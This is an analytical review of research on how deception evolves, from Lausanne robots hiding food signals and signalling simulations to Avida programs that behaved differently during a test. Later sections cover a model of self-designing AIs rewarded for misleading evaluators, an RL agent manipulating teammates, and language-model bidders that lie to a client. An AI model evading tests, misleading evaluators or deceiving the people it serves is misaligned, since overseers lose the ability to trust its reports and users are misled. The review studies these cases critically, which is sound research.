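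The stages overlapped in the 2009 experiment, but each created the conditions for the next. Each stage required a change either in how robots responded to lights or in when they produced them, but not both. The later comparison with blind robots supports this account, because the lights of unrelated robots stayed more reliable when no robot could respond to them.

Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, studied a similar order of events in a digital ecosystem where prey could evolve to look poisonous or harmless. The predators rapidly evolved to respond to cues. Mimicry, like hiding, depends on such a response, because a harmless animal gains nothing by looking poisonous until predators avoid animals that look that way.

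### Food signals and poison signals

A code that partners already use is much harder to change. In the 2007 experiment, Floreano and colleagues found two such codes among clones under group selection. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up mainly at the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up mainly at the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Marking the food worked better, averaging 259.6 points against 197.0 for marking the poison, but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations.

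Floreano and colleagues explain this with a fitness valley. A code works only if the signal and the response match:

| | Robots approach blue light | Robots avoid blue light |
|---|---|---|
| Lights mark the food | Robots find the food (about 260 points) | Robots drive each other away from the food |
| Lights mark the poison | Robots lead each other to the poison | Robots stay away from the poison (about 197 points) |

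A population that marks the poison has to pass through one of the two mismatched combinations to start marking the food, unless signal and response change together. All ten robots in a group were clones, so a mutation affected all of them at once, but separate weights controlled the light and the tracks. A group that began to light up at the food would therefore still have avoided blue light.

Several simultaneous mutations in the same genome could in principle skip the valley, but this is unlikely. Each bit flips with a probability of 0.01, and the computer made 100 new genomes per generation for each population of clones, or 20,000 over 200 generations. In that many genomes, a particular pair of flips would occur together about twice. A particular set of three would occur in about one population in 50, and a set of four in about one in 5,000. Eight weights connect blue light to the tracks,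 and turning avoidance into attraction would probably require changing several of them and at least one weight that controls the light.

A robot that changes its signals among partners confuses them, and its group does worse. Hiding from rivals avoids this problem because it doesn't require their agreement. A robot that turns off its light benefits for as long as its rivals keep responding as they did before.

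Some populations switched codes in treatments where the poison signal was weaker. In populations that marked the poison, robots detecting it had their lights on 82.3% of the time among clones under group selection, but only 18.3% among clones under individual selection and 24.0% among unrelated robots under group selection. During the last 200 generations, three populations of individually selected clones and one population of unrelated robots under group selection switched to marking the food.

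A weak signal makes the fitness valley shallower. If robots light up only about a fifth of the time at the poison, others gain little by avoiding blue light and lose little when the code breaks down. But selection was also less efficient in the treatments where switches occurred, which makes it easier for a population to drift through slightly lower scores. Four switches are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

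### One signal or two

Populations that evolve in identical conditions can also end up with different codes. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, evolved 20 populations of cooperating robots for 1,000 generations. Each population consisted of 100 groups of 20 clones. The 3-by-3-metre arena contained no poison and one food disc, 32 cm across, at a random location. A robot could detect the food only while on top of it, and its score was the proportion of the 1,200 time steps that it spent there. Robots could emit green or blue light, but not both at once. The computer selected genomes by individual scores, but this still favoured guiding others to the food because the robots in each group were clones.

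In all 20 populations, robots evolved to emit one colour, green or blue, for an average of 86% of the time they spent on the food. The researchers call this the primary colour and the other the secondary colour. In 11 populations, robots hardly used the secondary colour. In the other nine, they emitted it away from the food, so it marked places where there was none. They did this 41% of the time on average across all 20 populations, which implies about 90% in the nine that used the secondary colour.

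The difference emerged early. In one-signal populations, the primary colour on the food became more common than the secondary colour elsewhere within ten generations, and the secondary colour had almost disappeared by generation 50. In two-signal populations, the secondary colour elsewhere remained at least as common as the primary colour on the food.

To find out which lights the robots relied on, Wischmann and colleagues blocked one type of light at a time and measured how well the robots did without it. They repeated this for every generation of every population:

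| Blocked light | Populations with one signal | Populations with two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Primary colour on the food | Lower scores from generation 20 | Lower scores |
| Primary colour elsewhere | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Secondary colour on the food | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Secondary colour elsewhere | No significant effect | Lower scores in every generation after the first |

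The results for the secondary colour away from the food are the most informative. In nine populations, robots benefited from it almost from the beginning, so selection favoured keeping it. In the other 11, it made no detectable difference, so there was no selection to preserve it.

The simpler system was also more efficient. Populations with one signal scored 0.196 on average, and those with two scored 0.168. Wischmann and colleagues give the difference as 15.3%, although these averages imply 16.7%. They attribute the lack of switching to the same kind of valley as the one between the food and poison codes.

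The network's design suggests that a shortage of suitable mutations did not cause this valley. Each colour had its own output, and a robot lit up in the colour with the higher output if at least one was above zero. The floor sensor's input was at its maximum on the food and its minimum elsewhere, presumably 1 and −1. Ignoring the camera, a positive weight from this sensor to the primary colour's output turns that colour on at the food and off elsewhere. If the weight to the secondary colour's output is negative, the robot shows the secondary colour everywhere except at the food, which gives two signals. If that weight is positive but smaller than the primary colour's, the robot shows the primary colour at the food and is dark elsewhere, which gives one signal.

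A single bit determines whether a weight is positive or negative. With 100 new genomes per generation, a mutation that flipped this bit would have appeared about once per generation in each population, so senders in the populations with two signals could have changed to the simpler system many times. The mutation presumably failed to spread because the other robots in the group, which shared it but still responded to lights in the old way, did worse without the second signal.

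### When populations met

After 1,000 generations, Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from each of two populations in the same arena, where at most 14 of the 20 could fit at the food. They tested every pair of populations, running 760,000 group tests in total.

| | Score within own population | Score in mixed contests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.196 | 0.111 | −43.6% |
| Two signals | 0.168 | 0.14 | −16.1% |

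The populations that did better alone did worse in the contests. No robot had met robots from other populations during evolution, so selection could not have favoured the second signal for its value in competition. One possible reason for the reversal is that the same colour could mean different things in different populations. For example, if green marks the food in a population with one signal but marks its absence in a population with two, robots from the first population would approach green lights that their rivals emit far from the food, even though the rivals had not evolved to mislead them. The reported averages don't show how much of the reversal this explains, but comparing contests where the colour meanings conflicted with contests where they matched would.

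In *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, a review of research on animal communication, Ord (2026) cites the experiment as an example of how the order of mutations can shape evolution. Wischmann and colleagues also emphasise the order in which new traits arose. The 20 populations had identical arenas, but each began with its own 100 random genomes. In the populations that ended up with two signals, blocking the secondary colour lowered scores as early as the second generation. This suggests that chance differences in the starting genomes may have mattered at least as much as the order of later mutations. Running evolution several times from the same starting genomes would help separate the two effects. If the starting genomes decided the outcome, all the runs should end with the same system.

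### Strategies that need several parts

Turning off a light is about as simple as concealment gets. Mitri mentions a more complicated case, ravens that distract others from their real cache by misleading them into searching empty ones. A raven that does this presumably has to remember where its food is, go somewhere else while a rival is watching, and get back to the food before the rival does. Going to an empty cache would waste effort without the other steps.

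The Lausanne robots could not have evolved elaborate deception, gradually or suddenly, because their networks had almost no memory and no layer between inputs and outputs. We therefore cannot infer how hard elaborate deception is to evolve from its absence in these experiments, or from how quickly the robots evolved to turn off their lights.

The closest comparison is Bernard and colleagues' experiment on signal strength. Their networks had memory, and signal strength was useless until senders varied it with the food's location and receivers responded to it. For almost 800 generations, average scores stayed at the level possible without communication, but all 40 populations eventually evolved to use signal strength. However, sender and receiver shared a score, so any improvement in the receiver's response also benefited the sender. Among rivals, selection would favor receivers that stopped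 responding to a misleading signal, which could make a strategy with several parts even slower to evolve.

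## Do other artificial-life systems evolve deception?

The robots that hid the location of food all came from one laboratory in Lausanne, with one simulator and nearly the same arena and controller. Other groups have evolved simulated agents with different tasks and different ways of choosing parents. If those agents also hide information or lie, the Lausanne result is less likely to be specific to one design.

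### Signals that help only the hearer

Mirolli and Parisi (2005), in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, simulated organisms that searched for mushrooms. An organism started at one end of a corridor of 11 cells, with an edible or poisonous mushroom in the last cell. It could see which kind of mushroom was there only from the cell just before it. A second organism, chosen at random from the population of 100, stood near the mushroom and sent a signal of two numbers. An edible mushroom added 30 points, a poisonous one subtracted 5, and each step subtracted 1. A good signal could save the hearer a pointless walk to a poisonous mushroom, but the speaker gained nothing from sending it.

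Each organism faced 420 mushrooms, half of them poisonous. The maximum score was 4,200 points, which the researchers rescaled to 1. Organisms that ignored the signals could reach at most 0.55, because they had to walk up to every poisonous mushroom to check it.

In all ten runs, the signals went through the same cycle. At first, organisms ignored them and scored about 0.55. The signals became informative anyway, because the two hidden units that controlled them also had to respond differently to edible and poisonous mushrooms for the organism to feed well. The signal was a cue, like the light from a crowd of randomly flashing robots. Organisms that responded to it scored more and spread. Then the signals suddenly became misleading and scores collapsed. Organisms evolved to ignore the signals again, and the cycle restarted.

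The first two stages match the Lausanne experiment. The Lausanne robots could turn off their lights, but these organisms sent two numbers in every trial, so information could disappear only if the numbers became wrong or inconsistent. When it did, hearers scored lower than they could have by ignoring the signals.

It is less clear that selection favoured lying. The researchers' measure of signal quality falls when some speakers reverse the code, but also when speakers become erratic. The advantage of lying was also small. If all hearers trust the signals and one speaker reverses them, it misleads hearers in about 420 trials. In half of these, the hearer misses an edible mushroom that would have gained it a net 20 points, and in the other half it wastes nine steps, losing one point for each. The total loss is 6,090 points, spread over 99 rivals, so each loses only about 1.5% of the maximum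 score. The liar's own score doesn't change, so it gains only because its rivals do slightly worse.

The experiments with siblings suggest that this small advantage mattered. Each organism had a full sibling, and the researchers varied how often the speaker was the hearer's sibling. A liar's sibling carries the same gene for lying about half the time, so lying to siblings harms copies of that gene. By a rough calculation from the figures above, lying is no longer advantageous once about 2–3% of signals go to siblings. When siblings spoke in 1% of trials, the results were practically the same as with random speakers. Signals and scores were better at 5%, and at 10% they were nearly as good as when siblings always spoke.

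Mirolli and Parisi stabilised the signals in another way, by letting the speaker signal only once, at the start of the trial. The hearer had to repeat the signal to itself to remember it, so an organism that produced bad signals would confuse itself. Average scores fluctuated between 0.78 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 when speakers signalled throughout.

The Lausanne robots may also have gone through cycles that the published average doesn't show. The mushroom eaters' scores, averaged over ten runs, stayed near 0.65, which shows little of the rises and collapses in each run. The curve for the Lausanne robots, in which the information in their lights settles at a low level, is an average over 20 populations. It could have looked much the same if individual populations had cycled out of step with each other.

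### Misleading the neighbours

An older simulation had a similar problem with liars. In *Altruism in the evolution of communication*, Ackley and Littman (1994) placed organisms in small groups that mostly bred locally, so speakers were usually talking to relatives. Truthful signals evolved even though they brought the speaker no tangible benefit, but they also created opportunities for what they call "information parasites".

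Tal (1998), in seminar notes under the same title, describes groups of eight organisms on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. The organisms could see only a short distance but hear each other well, and they had to find food and avoid predators. Without communication, the best possible score was −12. Tal labels each type of organism by the score it gets in a group of its own clones.

How organisms migrated between groups had a large effect on whether communication lasted. In one version, communicators of type 26 appeared, but type −12 evolved a way to mislead them and almost wiped them out. When the researchers combined random migration with migration that depended on scores, communicators of type 58 appeared, but they too were soon misled and almost wiped out. With only score-dependent migration, communication became stable after about 100,000 simulated days, and the best communicators were of type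 142. A single disruptive organism could no longer destroy a successful group.

The type labels suggest why. A type that scores −12 among its own clones can do well only while it has communicators to exploit. Once it takes over a group, that group scores poorly and, if migration depends on scores, presumably sends out few migrants. This is false signalling, but there is very little evidence of how often it evolves, because Ackley and Littman ran each version only once or twice.

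Local groups don't always produce honest signals. In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble (1999) arranged 100 individuals on a grid where neighbours signalled to each other and competed to reproduce. Signals that helped only the receiver did not evolve. One possible reason is that a helped neighbour also competed with the signaller for the same few squares, whereas in Ackley and Littman's simulation a successful group could send its offspring elsewhere.

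*Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World* (Reggia et al., 2001) found that food signals were most likely to evolve when food was hard to find but each source held a lot of it. This fits the explanation for the Lausanne result, where space around the food was scarce. Sharers do not always lose out, however. *Why information can be free* reports that speakers reliably outcompeted free riders, even though sharing knowledge meant giving up a competitive advantage.

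### When interests conflict, signals usually disappear

Noble's main experiment uses one simple game to cover a wide range of conflicts. A state is high or low with equal probability. For example, high could mean that the signaller has found food. Only the signaller knows the state. It can send a signal, which subtracts 1 from its payoff, and the receiver can respond, which subtracts 1 from the receiver's payoff. If the state is high and the receiver responds, the signaller gets P_S and the receiver gets P_R.

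Honest signalling is stable only if

P_S > 1 and P_R > 1

because otherwise the signaller would do better to stay silent or the receiver would do better not to respond. If sharing food causes crowding, P_S is negative.

Noble let both payoffs take every whole number from −5 to 5, which gives 121 combinations, and evolved 25 populations for each. He did this once with populations that began honest and once with populations that began silent. After 500 generations, no communication remained under any conflict of interest, whether the populations had started honest or silent. Some communication evolved temporarily when receivers had only a little to lose by responding.

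Lying had no benefit in this game, because the receiver's response didn't affect the signaller when the state was low. Noble therefore ran a variant in which the signaller gained from every response, and almost no communication evolved. Receivers either always responded or never did, depending on which was better for them on average. If P_R is 4, for instance, a receiver that always responds gains 4 half the time and loses 1 every time, for an average gain of 1 without using the signals. When Noble made signallers lose five times as much by signalling in the low state as in the high state, most of the communication returned.

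In two other variants, signals evolved that benefited the signaller at the receiver's expense, at least when the signaller had a lot to gain. In the first, receivers got a bonus for responding to weak signals, as animals might if the same senses also helped them find food. In the second, the receivers' response threshold mutated at a tenth of the usual rate.

These signals were not false, since they still indicated the high state, but they were manipulative because the receiver responded at a net loss. Noble also found the second variant puzzling. If slow mutation had simply kept the receivers from catching up, their thresholds should have been lower than in the original, but under conflict they averaged about 4 in both.

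Signals evolve easily when there is no conflict. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, simulated robots that needed to find a mate evolved signals in 99 of 100 runs. Even there, something like concealment may have evolved. A third robot could overhear one side of an exchange and might reach the mate first. In nine populations, robots evolved signals whose meaning depended on both sides of the exchange, so hearing one side was not enough to work it out. The researchers suggest that eavesdropping may have favoured such signals, but they did not test this.

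These simulations make it unlikely that the Lausanne result is specific to one arena. Unrelated agents with conflicting interests rarely keep informing each other, whatever their bodies or tasks. Whether they go silent or mislead each other depends partly on whether the design lets them stay silent. Noble's signallers and the robots had that option and mostly used it, whereas the mushroom eaters had to signal, and their signals became misleading.

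### Programs that behaved differently when tested

Evolved programs have also misled the people running the experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers. One concerns Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that perform certain tasks run faster, so they copy themselves sooner.

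Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed constant at first but then began to rise.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed not to reproduce in the test. Outside the test, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

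No organism needed to represent the test or its designer. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop when it receives the particular inputs used in the test. If those inputs are rare elsewhere, the mutation does almost no harm there. The test doesn't remove the mutant either, because it deletes only organisms that are faster than their parents. From then on, parent and offspring both have a copying rate of zero in the test, so it cannot detect a mutation that doubles the offspring's speed elsewhere.

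Lehman and colleagues don't report the sequence of mutations, but this path shows how easy the change could have been. It needs one nearly harmless step, after which every increase in speed is an advantage. Much of the selection also came from the test, which deleted organisms that were faster everywhere and left those that were faster only outside it.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of appearing slow in a single test, and if it passes, it can benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during the experiment and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

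By a functional definition, the first trick is a better example of deception than robots turning off their lights. The test measured a copying rate of zero, which would normally mean the organism was no threat to the experiment. The organism was a threat, and it survived because the result was misleading.

The case is an anecdote, however. Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of runs, the copying rates or a listing of the evolved code. They also selected their 32 stories from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results. The story is good evidence that selection can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

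In most of the other cases in the collection, the test was weak, and what evolved behaved the same way inside and outside it. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted lists. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Any user would have noticed the fault, because the program would have returned an empty list to them too. Ofria's organisms were harder to catch because they behaved differently outside the test.

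### A theory in which deception is part of fitness

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London analyses what happens when success depends partly on misleading an evaluator. Harris imagines AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each system receives. That allocation is a system's fitness because it determines how many descendants the system has.

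Unlike a mutation in a robot's genome, a redesign can change a program completely, and Harris assumes that no lineage returns to an earlier design. These assumptions alone don't guarantee that fitness rises, since a program might design worse successors. Harris therefore also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest fitness of any reachable program.

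To study deception, Harris describes each program by its capability, c, and its strategy for misleading evaluators, d. Its fitness is

f = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

where f_C is what the program earns through real usefulness and f_D is what it earns by misleading evaluators. He also assumes that the two evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. Any reachable level of capability can then occur together with any reachable level of deception. The total can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so evolution maximises both.

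An invented example with four locked programs shows how this works. Each starts with a quarter of the population, and in every generation its numbers are multiplied by its fitness:

| Program | f_C | f_D | Fitness | Share after 10 generations | Share after 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and deceptive | 6 | 1 | 7 | 82% | 99% |
| Capable and honest | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18% | 1% |
| Less capable and deceptive | 2 | 1 | 3 | less than 0.1% | almost 0% |
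| Less capable and honest | 2 | 0 | 2 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Although deception contributes only a seventh of the winner's fitness, the honest programs almost disappear because they compete with programs that are just as capable and also deceive.

The claim that deception spreads when it is rewarded is close to an assumption of the model. The independence of the two parts is more questionable. If they are not independent, average fitness still approaches the highest reachable total, but that total may not include the most deception or the most capability.

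Suppose that deceiving evaluators takes resources a program could otherwise use to be useful. If deception adds 1 point but lowers f_C from 6 to 4, the deceptive program has a fitness of 5 and loses to an honest program with 6. If deception lowers f_C only to 5.5, the deceptive program wins with 6.5, and users get a less capable system than the honest one.

Deception might instead work only for capable programs. If the less capable programs in the table could not fool anyone, the capable and deceptive program would still win. But deception would bring no advantage until capable programs appeared, so tests of the early programs would find little of it.

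Evaluators might also punish clumsy deception. Suppose a clumsy deceiver has a fitness of 3, an honest program 6 and a skilled deceiver 7, and that only clumsy deceivers can design skilled ones. In Harris's model, this fitness valley only delays the skilled deceivers. Unless clumsy deceivers have zero fitness and so leave no descendants, the theorem guarantees that average fitness will eventually approach 7. Real populations are finite, though, so a lineage of clumsy deceivers can die out before it produces a skilled one. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the process takes.

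Harris acknowledges that the AI systems in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to what humans do, and that they can't combine parts of different designs. He suggests that basing fitness on objective tasks instead of human judgment could remove the pressure to deceive evaluators, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks.

Removing human judgment from a test would stop selection for fooling people, but organisms could still be selected for recognising the test. Ofria's experiment shows how serious this problem can be. His test was fully automatic and measured something objective, yet organisms evolved to behave differently during it than they did elsewhere.

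### Rivals can stop listening

Deceiving a rival tends to become less useful as it becomes more common. The mushroom eaters evolved to ignore signals after the signals became misleading, and the Lausanne robots became less attracted to light as it revealed less about the food. A fixed test doesn't adapt, so in Avida an organism that stopped copying itself in the test gained just as much when thousands of others did the same. In Harris's model, too, deception adds the same amount to fitness in every generation. Noble's receivers fall between these two cases because they mutated slowly, so signallers could exploit them for longer than usual.

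However, rivals sometimes do worse if they stop responding to a signal that may be false. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) mentions harmless moths that imitate the sounds of toxic ones to deter bats. A bat that ignored the sound would also eat toxic moths. If, for example, a bat lost 5 points by eating a toxic moth and gained 2 by eating a harmless one, it should avoid all moths that make the sound as long as fewer than 5/7 of them, or about 71%, are harmless.

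Cope and McBurney studied the cooperative version of this effect. An outside source gave listeners useful signals that speakers could imitate. Listeners therefore had a reason to respond from the start, which helped communication emerge between partners. A reliable source of true signals can thus help new signalers whether they are honest or dishonest.

Ofria changed his test twice, and the organisms found a way around the first change. The second change worked because it replaced the separate test with a measurement of how fast organisms copied themselves in the environment where they lived, so they could appear slow only by copying themselves slowly there.

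## Do learning agents and language models deceive when they compete?

The Lausanne robots did not learn from experience, because each robot kept the same network for its whole life. A learning agent changes its own behaviour, and gradient training is only one way to do this. Other agents keep a table of how well each action has worked, plan ahead with a built-in model of their opponent, or rewrite the instructions they follow. Only experiments with gradient training directly test whether the robots' result also holds for systems trained that way.

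### Asking for water

John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game to show how honest signals can last between two animals with different interests. The game is named after an Elizabethan poet and soldier who is said to have given his water to another wounded man. In the game, a donor has water and a beneficiary may be thirsty, but only the beneficiary knows whether it is. The beneficiary can ask for the water, though asking lowers its own chance of survival. The donor then gives the water or keeps it.

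A donor that keeps the water is certain to survive, and one that gives it away survives with probability U. A beneficiary that gets the water without asking is certain to survive. Without water, a thirsty beneficiary dies, and one that is not thirsty survives with probability V. Asking multiplies the beneficiary's chance of survival by 1 − c. Each player's score is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness.

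Suppose U and V are both 0.9, r is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and the donor gives only when asked. A beneficiary scores 1.17 by asking, whether or not it is thirsty. By staying silent, it scores 0.30 if it is thirsty and 1.20 if it isn't, so it asks only when thirsty, and the signal is honest. If asking carried no penalty, a beneficiary that isn't thirsty would score 1.27 by asking, so it would do better to pretend.

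Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, let pairs of agents learn the game through Q-learning. Each agent kept a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action in every situation. After each round, it updated the value of the action it had just taken:

Q ← Q + α(R + γQ′ − Q)

Here R is the reward, Q′ is the highest value in the table for the next situation, α (0.9 in the main runs) sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ (0.1) sets how much future rewards count. The agents used no neural network or gradients. They played at random for 50 rounds and then increasingly chose the action with the highest value. Each pair played 500 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each set of parameters.

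| r | V | U | Most common beneficiary strategy | Most common donor strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Never ask (83.3% of runs) | Always keep (97.1%) |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Never ask (46.1%) | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Never ask (82.4%) | Always give (48.2%) |

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives the beneficiary no incentive to signal honestly. Their runs could hardly have shown otherwise. The beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so a request had nothing to reveal. Thirst wouldn't have mattered to the donor either. If the beneficiary is thirsty with probability p, a donor that gets no signal does best to give when

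r > (1 − U) / (1 − V + pV)

For the three rows of the table, this threshold is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05 when the beneficiary is thirsty, and 1.0, 0.11 and 0.2 when it is not. In each row, r is either above both values or below both, so the donor should do the same thing whether or not the beneficiary is thirsty. The agents' tables also listed only the previous round's actions, so a donor could not have learned to respond to the current request.

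These beneficiaries therefore went silent because they had learned to stop sending a useless signal that lowered their reward, not to conceal anything. Robots with a compass to the food stopped signalling for much the same reason. A test of deception would need thirst that varied from round to round, donors that could respond to the current request, and parameters like those in the worked example.

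### Hiding preferences from a seller

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied agents that do have something to hide. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away each one was, then sets prices for another apple and another orange. The buyer then has to buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

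A naive buyer treats each choice separately. Suppose it values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5, with the apple 1 step away and the orange 9 steps away. Subtracting the distance leaves 0.5 for the orange and −0.5 for the apple, so the buyer walks to the orange. A seller that expects naive buyers infers that this buyer values the orange at more than 9, and charges just under 9.

A more sophisticated buyer anticipates what the seller will infer. If it eats the nearby apple instead, it loses 0.5, but the seller no longer has evidence that the buyer loves oranges. Suppose the seller then charges 5 for each fruit. The buyer gains 4.5 on the orange, for a total of 4, compared with about 1 for the naive buyer.

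When the apple was very close, this buyer took it whatever its preferences were, so its choice revealed nothing. Alon and colleagues measured how much knowing the choice reduced uncertainty about the preferences. This quantity, called mutual information, fell substantially, particularly when one fruit was close. A seller that expected naive buyers drew false conclusions from the choice, but one that knew about the trick ignored the choice when the apple was very close, so the buyer only withheld information from it.

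The researchers then gave the buyer a model of the sceptical seller. This buyer had little opportunity to deceive the seller further. That is consistent with the robot experiments, in which rivals followed the robots' lights less as the lights became less informative.

These agents did not learn from experience. They calculated their best moves, using a model of the opponent and a depth of reasoning that the researchers had built in. The buyer's reward had no term for hiding, so the experiment shows that concealment can follow from an ordinary interest in low prices, but not that training would produce an agent able to reason in this way. The Lausanne robots, by contrast, hid the food without any model of their rivals.

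### Misleading messages on a shared channel

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) used gradient training on two small agents, a sender and a receiver, in a game where their interests conflicted to varying degrees. The agents communicated in proportion to how much they cooperated, and they could learn to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted.

An invented example shows how partial conflict can leave room for honesty. A sender knows a position on a circle, and a receiver picks a point after getting the sender's message. The point the sender wants picked and the point the receiver wants picked are a fixed angle apart. At 0° they want the same thing, and at 180° any gain for one is a loss for the other. Suppose each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and the one it wants. A receiver that guesses at random misses the sender's point by 90° on average.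 A receiver that knows the truth picks its own best point, which misses the sender's by the angle of conflict. The sender should therefore prefer honesty to silence if that angle is below 90°, and the reverse if it is above.

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave one agent a chance to exploit a team's honest communication. They first trained the team to cooperate on grid tasks, such as covering an area together. Each agent turned what it saw into a message, and its neighbours used these messages to decide where to go. The researchers then froze the team's weights, replaced one member with a new agent, and trained only that agent to maximise only its own reward.

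The newcomer's training used a policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. Here the calculation also covered the other agents' actions. Because messages passed through the other agents' networks, the algorithm could calculate how a small change in the newcomer's weights would alter its teammates' actions. It then adjusted the weights to make those actions more favourable to the newcomer, whereas no such calculation guides mutations in a robot's genome.

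The self-interested newcomer learned to manipulate the other agents and significantly outperformed a cooperative team. Manipulation emerged when the agents competed for limited rewards or resources. Blumenkamp and Prorok had left the other agents' rewards out of the newcomer's objective but had not rewarded it for harming its teammates. To find out what its messages conveyed, they trained a second network on the honest agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender had seen. Given the newcomer's messages, this network shows what an honest agent would have had to see to send them.

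This is good evidence that gradient training can turn an honest channel into a misleading one. But the teammates could not learn to distrust the newcomer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manipulation would have lasted. Mirolli and Parisi's mushroom eaters, by contrast, evolved to ignore misleading signals.

Using both evolution and gradient training on the same task would allow a more direct comparison. Cope and McBurney used both methods in their work on imitated signals, and imitation could help under either. However, their agents shared a reward, so they had no incentive to deceive.

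### Language models that rewrote their own instructions

A language model that can edit its own instructions can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a bidding contest with 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client sees only what the two bidders write, so either can win by misstating its price or schedule.

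Six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview, played the bidders. GPT-4o played the client and also audited the bidders, comparing each statement with the bidder's private profile and counting the falsehoods. The instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves in one version of the contest, while in the other the instructions were only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client.

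To adapt, a model reviewed a session of five rounds, wrote down what it had learned and revised its instructions. It did this once. Qwen's results changed as follows:

| Qwen, before and after one revision | Deception allowed | Deception not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.12 → 0.56 | 0.08 → 0.44 |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 94% → 98% | 88% → 94% |
| Turns with at least one falsehood | 70% → 82% | 52% → 68% |
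| Falsehoods per session | 3.88 → 3.82 | 3.62 → 3.74 |

The other five models also won more often after the revision. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously when agents adapt to competition, but the models were already deceiving before any revision. In every model and version, at least 84% of single-turn sessions contained a falsehood, even when the instructions did not mention deception, and the highest figure was 98%. These bidders therefore had little room to become less honest, unlike the robots, which began with random lights, and the self-interested agent on the grid, which joined an honest team.

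It is also unclear whether lying won the extra contracts. Where deception was allowed, Grok 4's win rate rose from 0.10 to 0.42 while the share of its sessions containing a falsehood stayed at 90%. GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.08 to 0.46 while its share of such sessions fell from 98% to 96%. Both models lied in a larger share of their turns, so the lies may have helped, but the revised instructions could also have improved the bids in other ways.

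The starting win rates are hard to interpret. They are identical to those in the single-turn contest, where the first and second bidders' win rates never add up to more than 0.20 for any combination of two models. Yet the client's instructions require a winner every time, and in the longer contests the two rates always add up to 1. If the client rejected most single-turn bids but always chose a winner in the longer contests, part of the improvement could come from the change of format, because even models that had learned nothing would win half of the longer contests on average.

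The reported rates of lying are also inconsistent with single-turn sessions. If each session had only one turn, the paper's formulas would give equal shares of sessions and turns containing a falsehood, but Qwen's starting figures are 94% of sessions and 70% of turns.

Using a model as judge seems to be a smaller problem. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions, and their choice of winner matched GPT-4o's in 96% of them. Agreement on which turns were deceptive was also high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

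Ying and colleagues also steered the revisions of three models, using ten scenarios. One set of instructions encouraged deception, and another told the models not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. The contest had no such penalty, as the client never saw the private profiles. With the honest guidance, Gemini won every contest. Under this guidance, Gemini and Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for models without guidance, and made them in fewer turns. The paper uses this count to measure "rhetorical intensity" and presents the result as honesty winning through greater intensity.

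This undermines the paper's comparison of how well honesty and deception transfer to new tasks. The researchers tested strategies from one scenario in nine others. Qwen won all nine after guidance towards deception and about six after guidance towards honesty. The difference of about three contests is small, and neither strategy was honest.

In the experiment, only one bidder revised its strategy, and only once, which does not show that deception is "evolutionarily stable," as claimed. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot do better. To show this, the researchers would have had to let deceptive bidders become common, introduce a few honest ones and follow both over many revisions.

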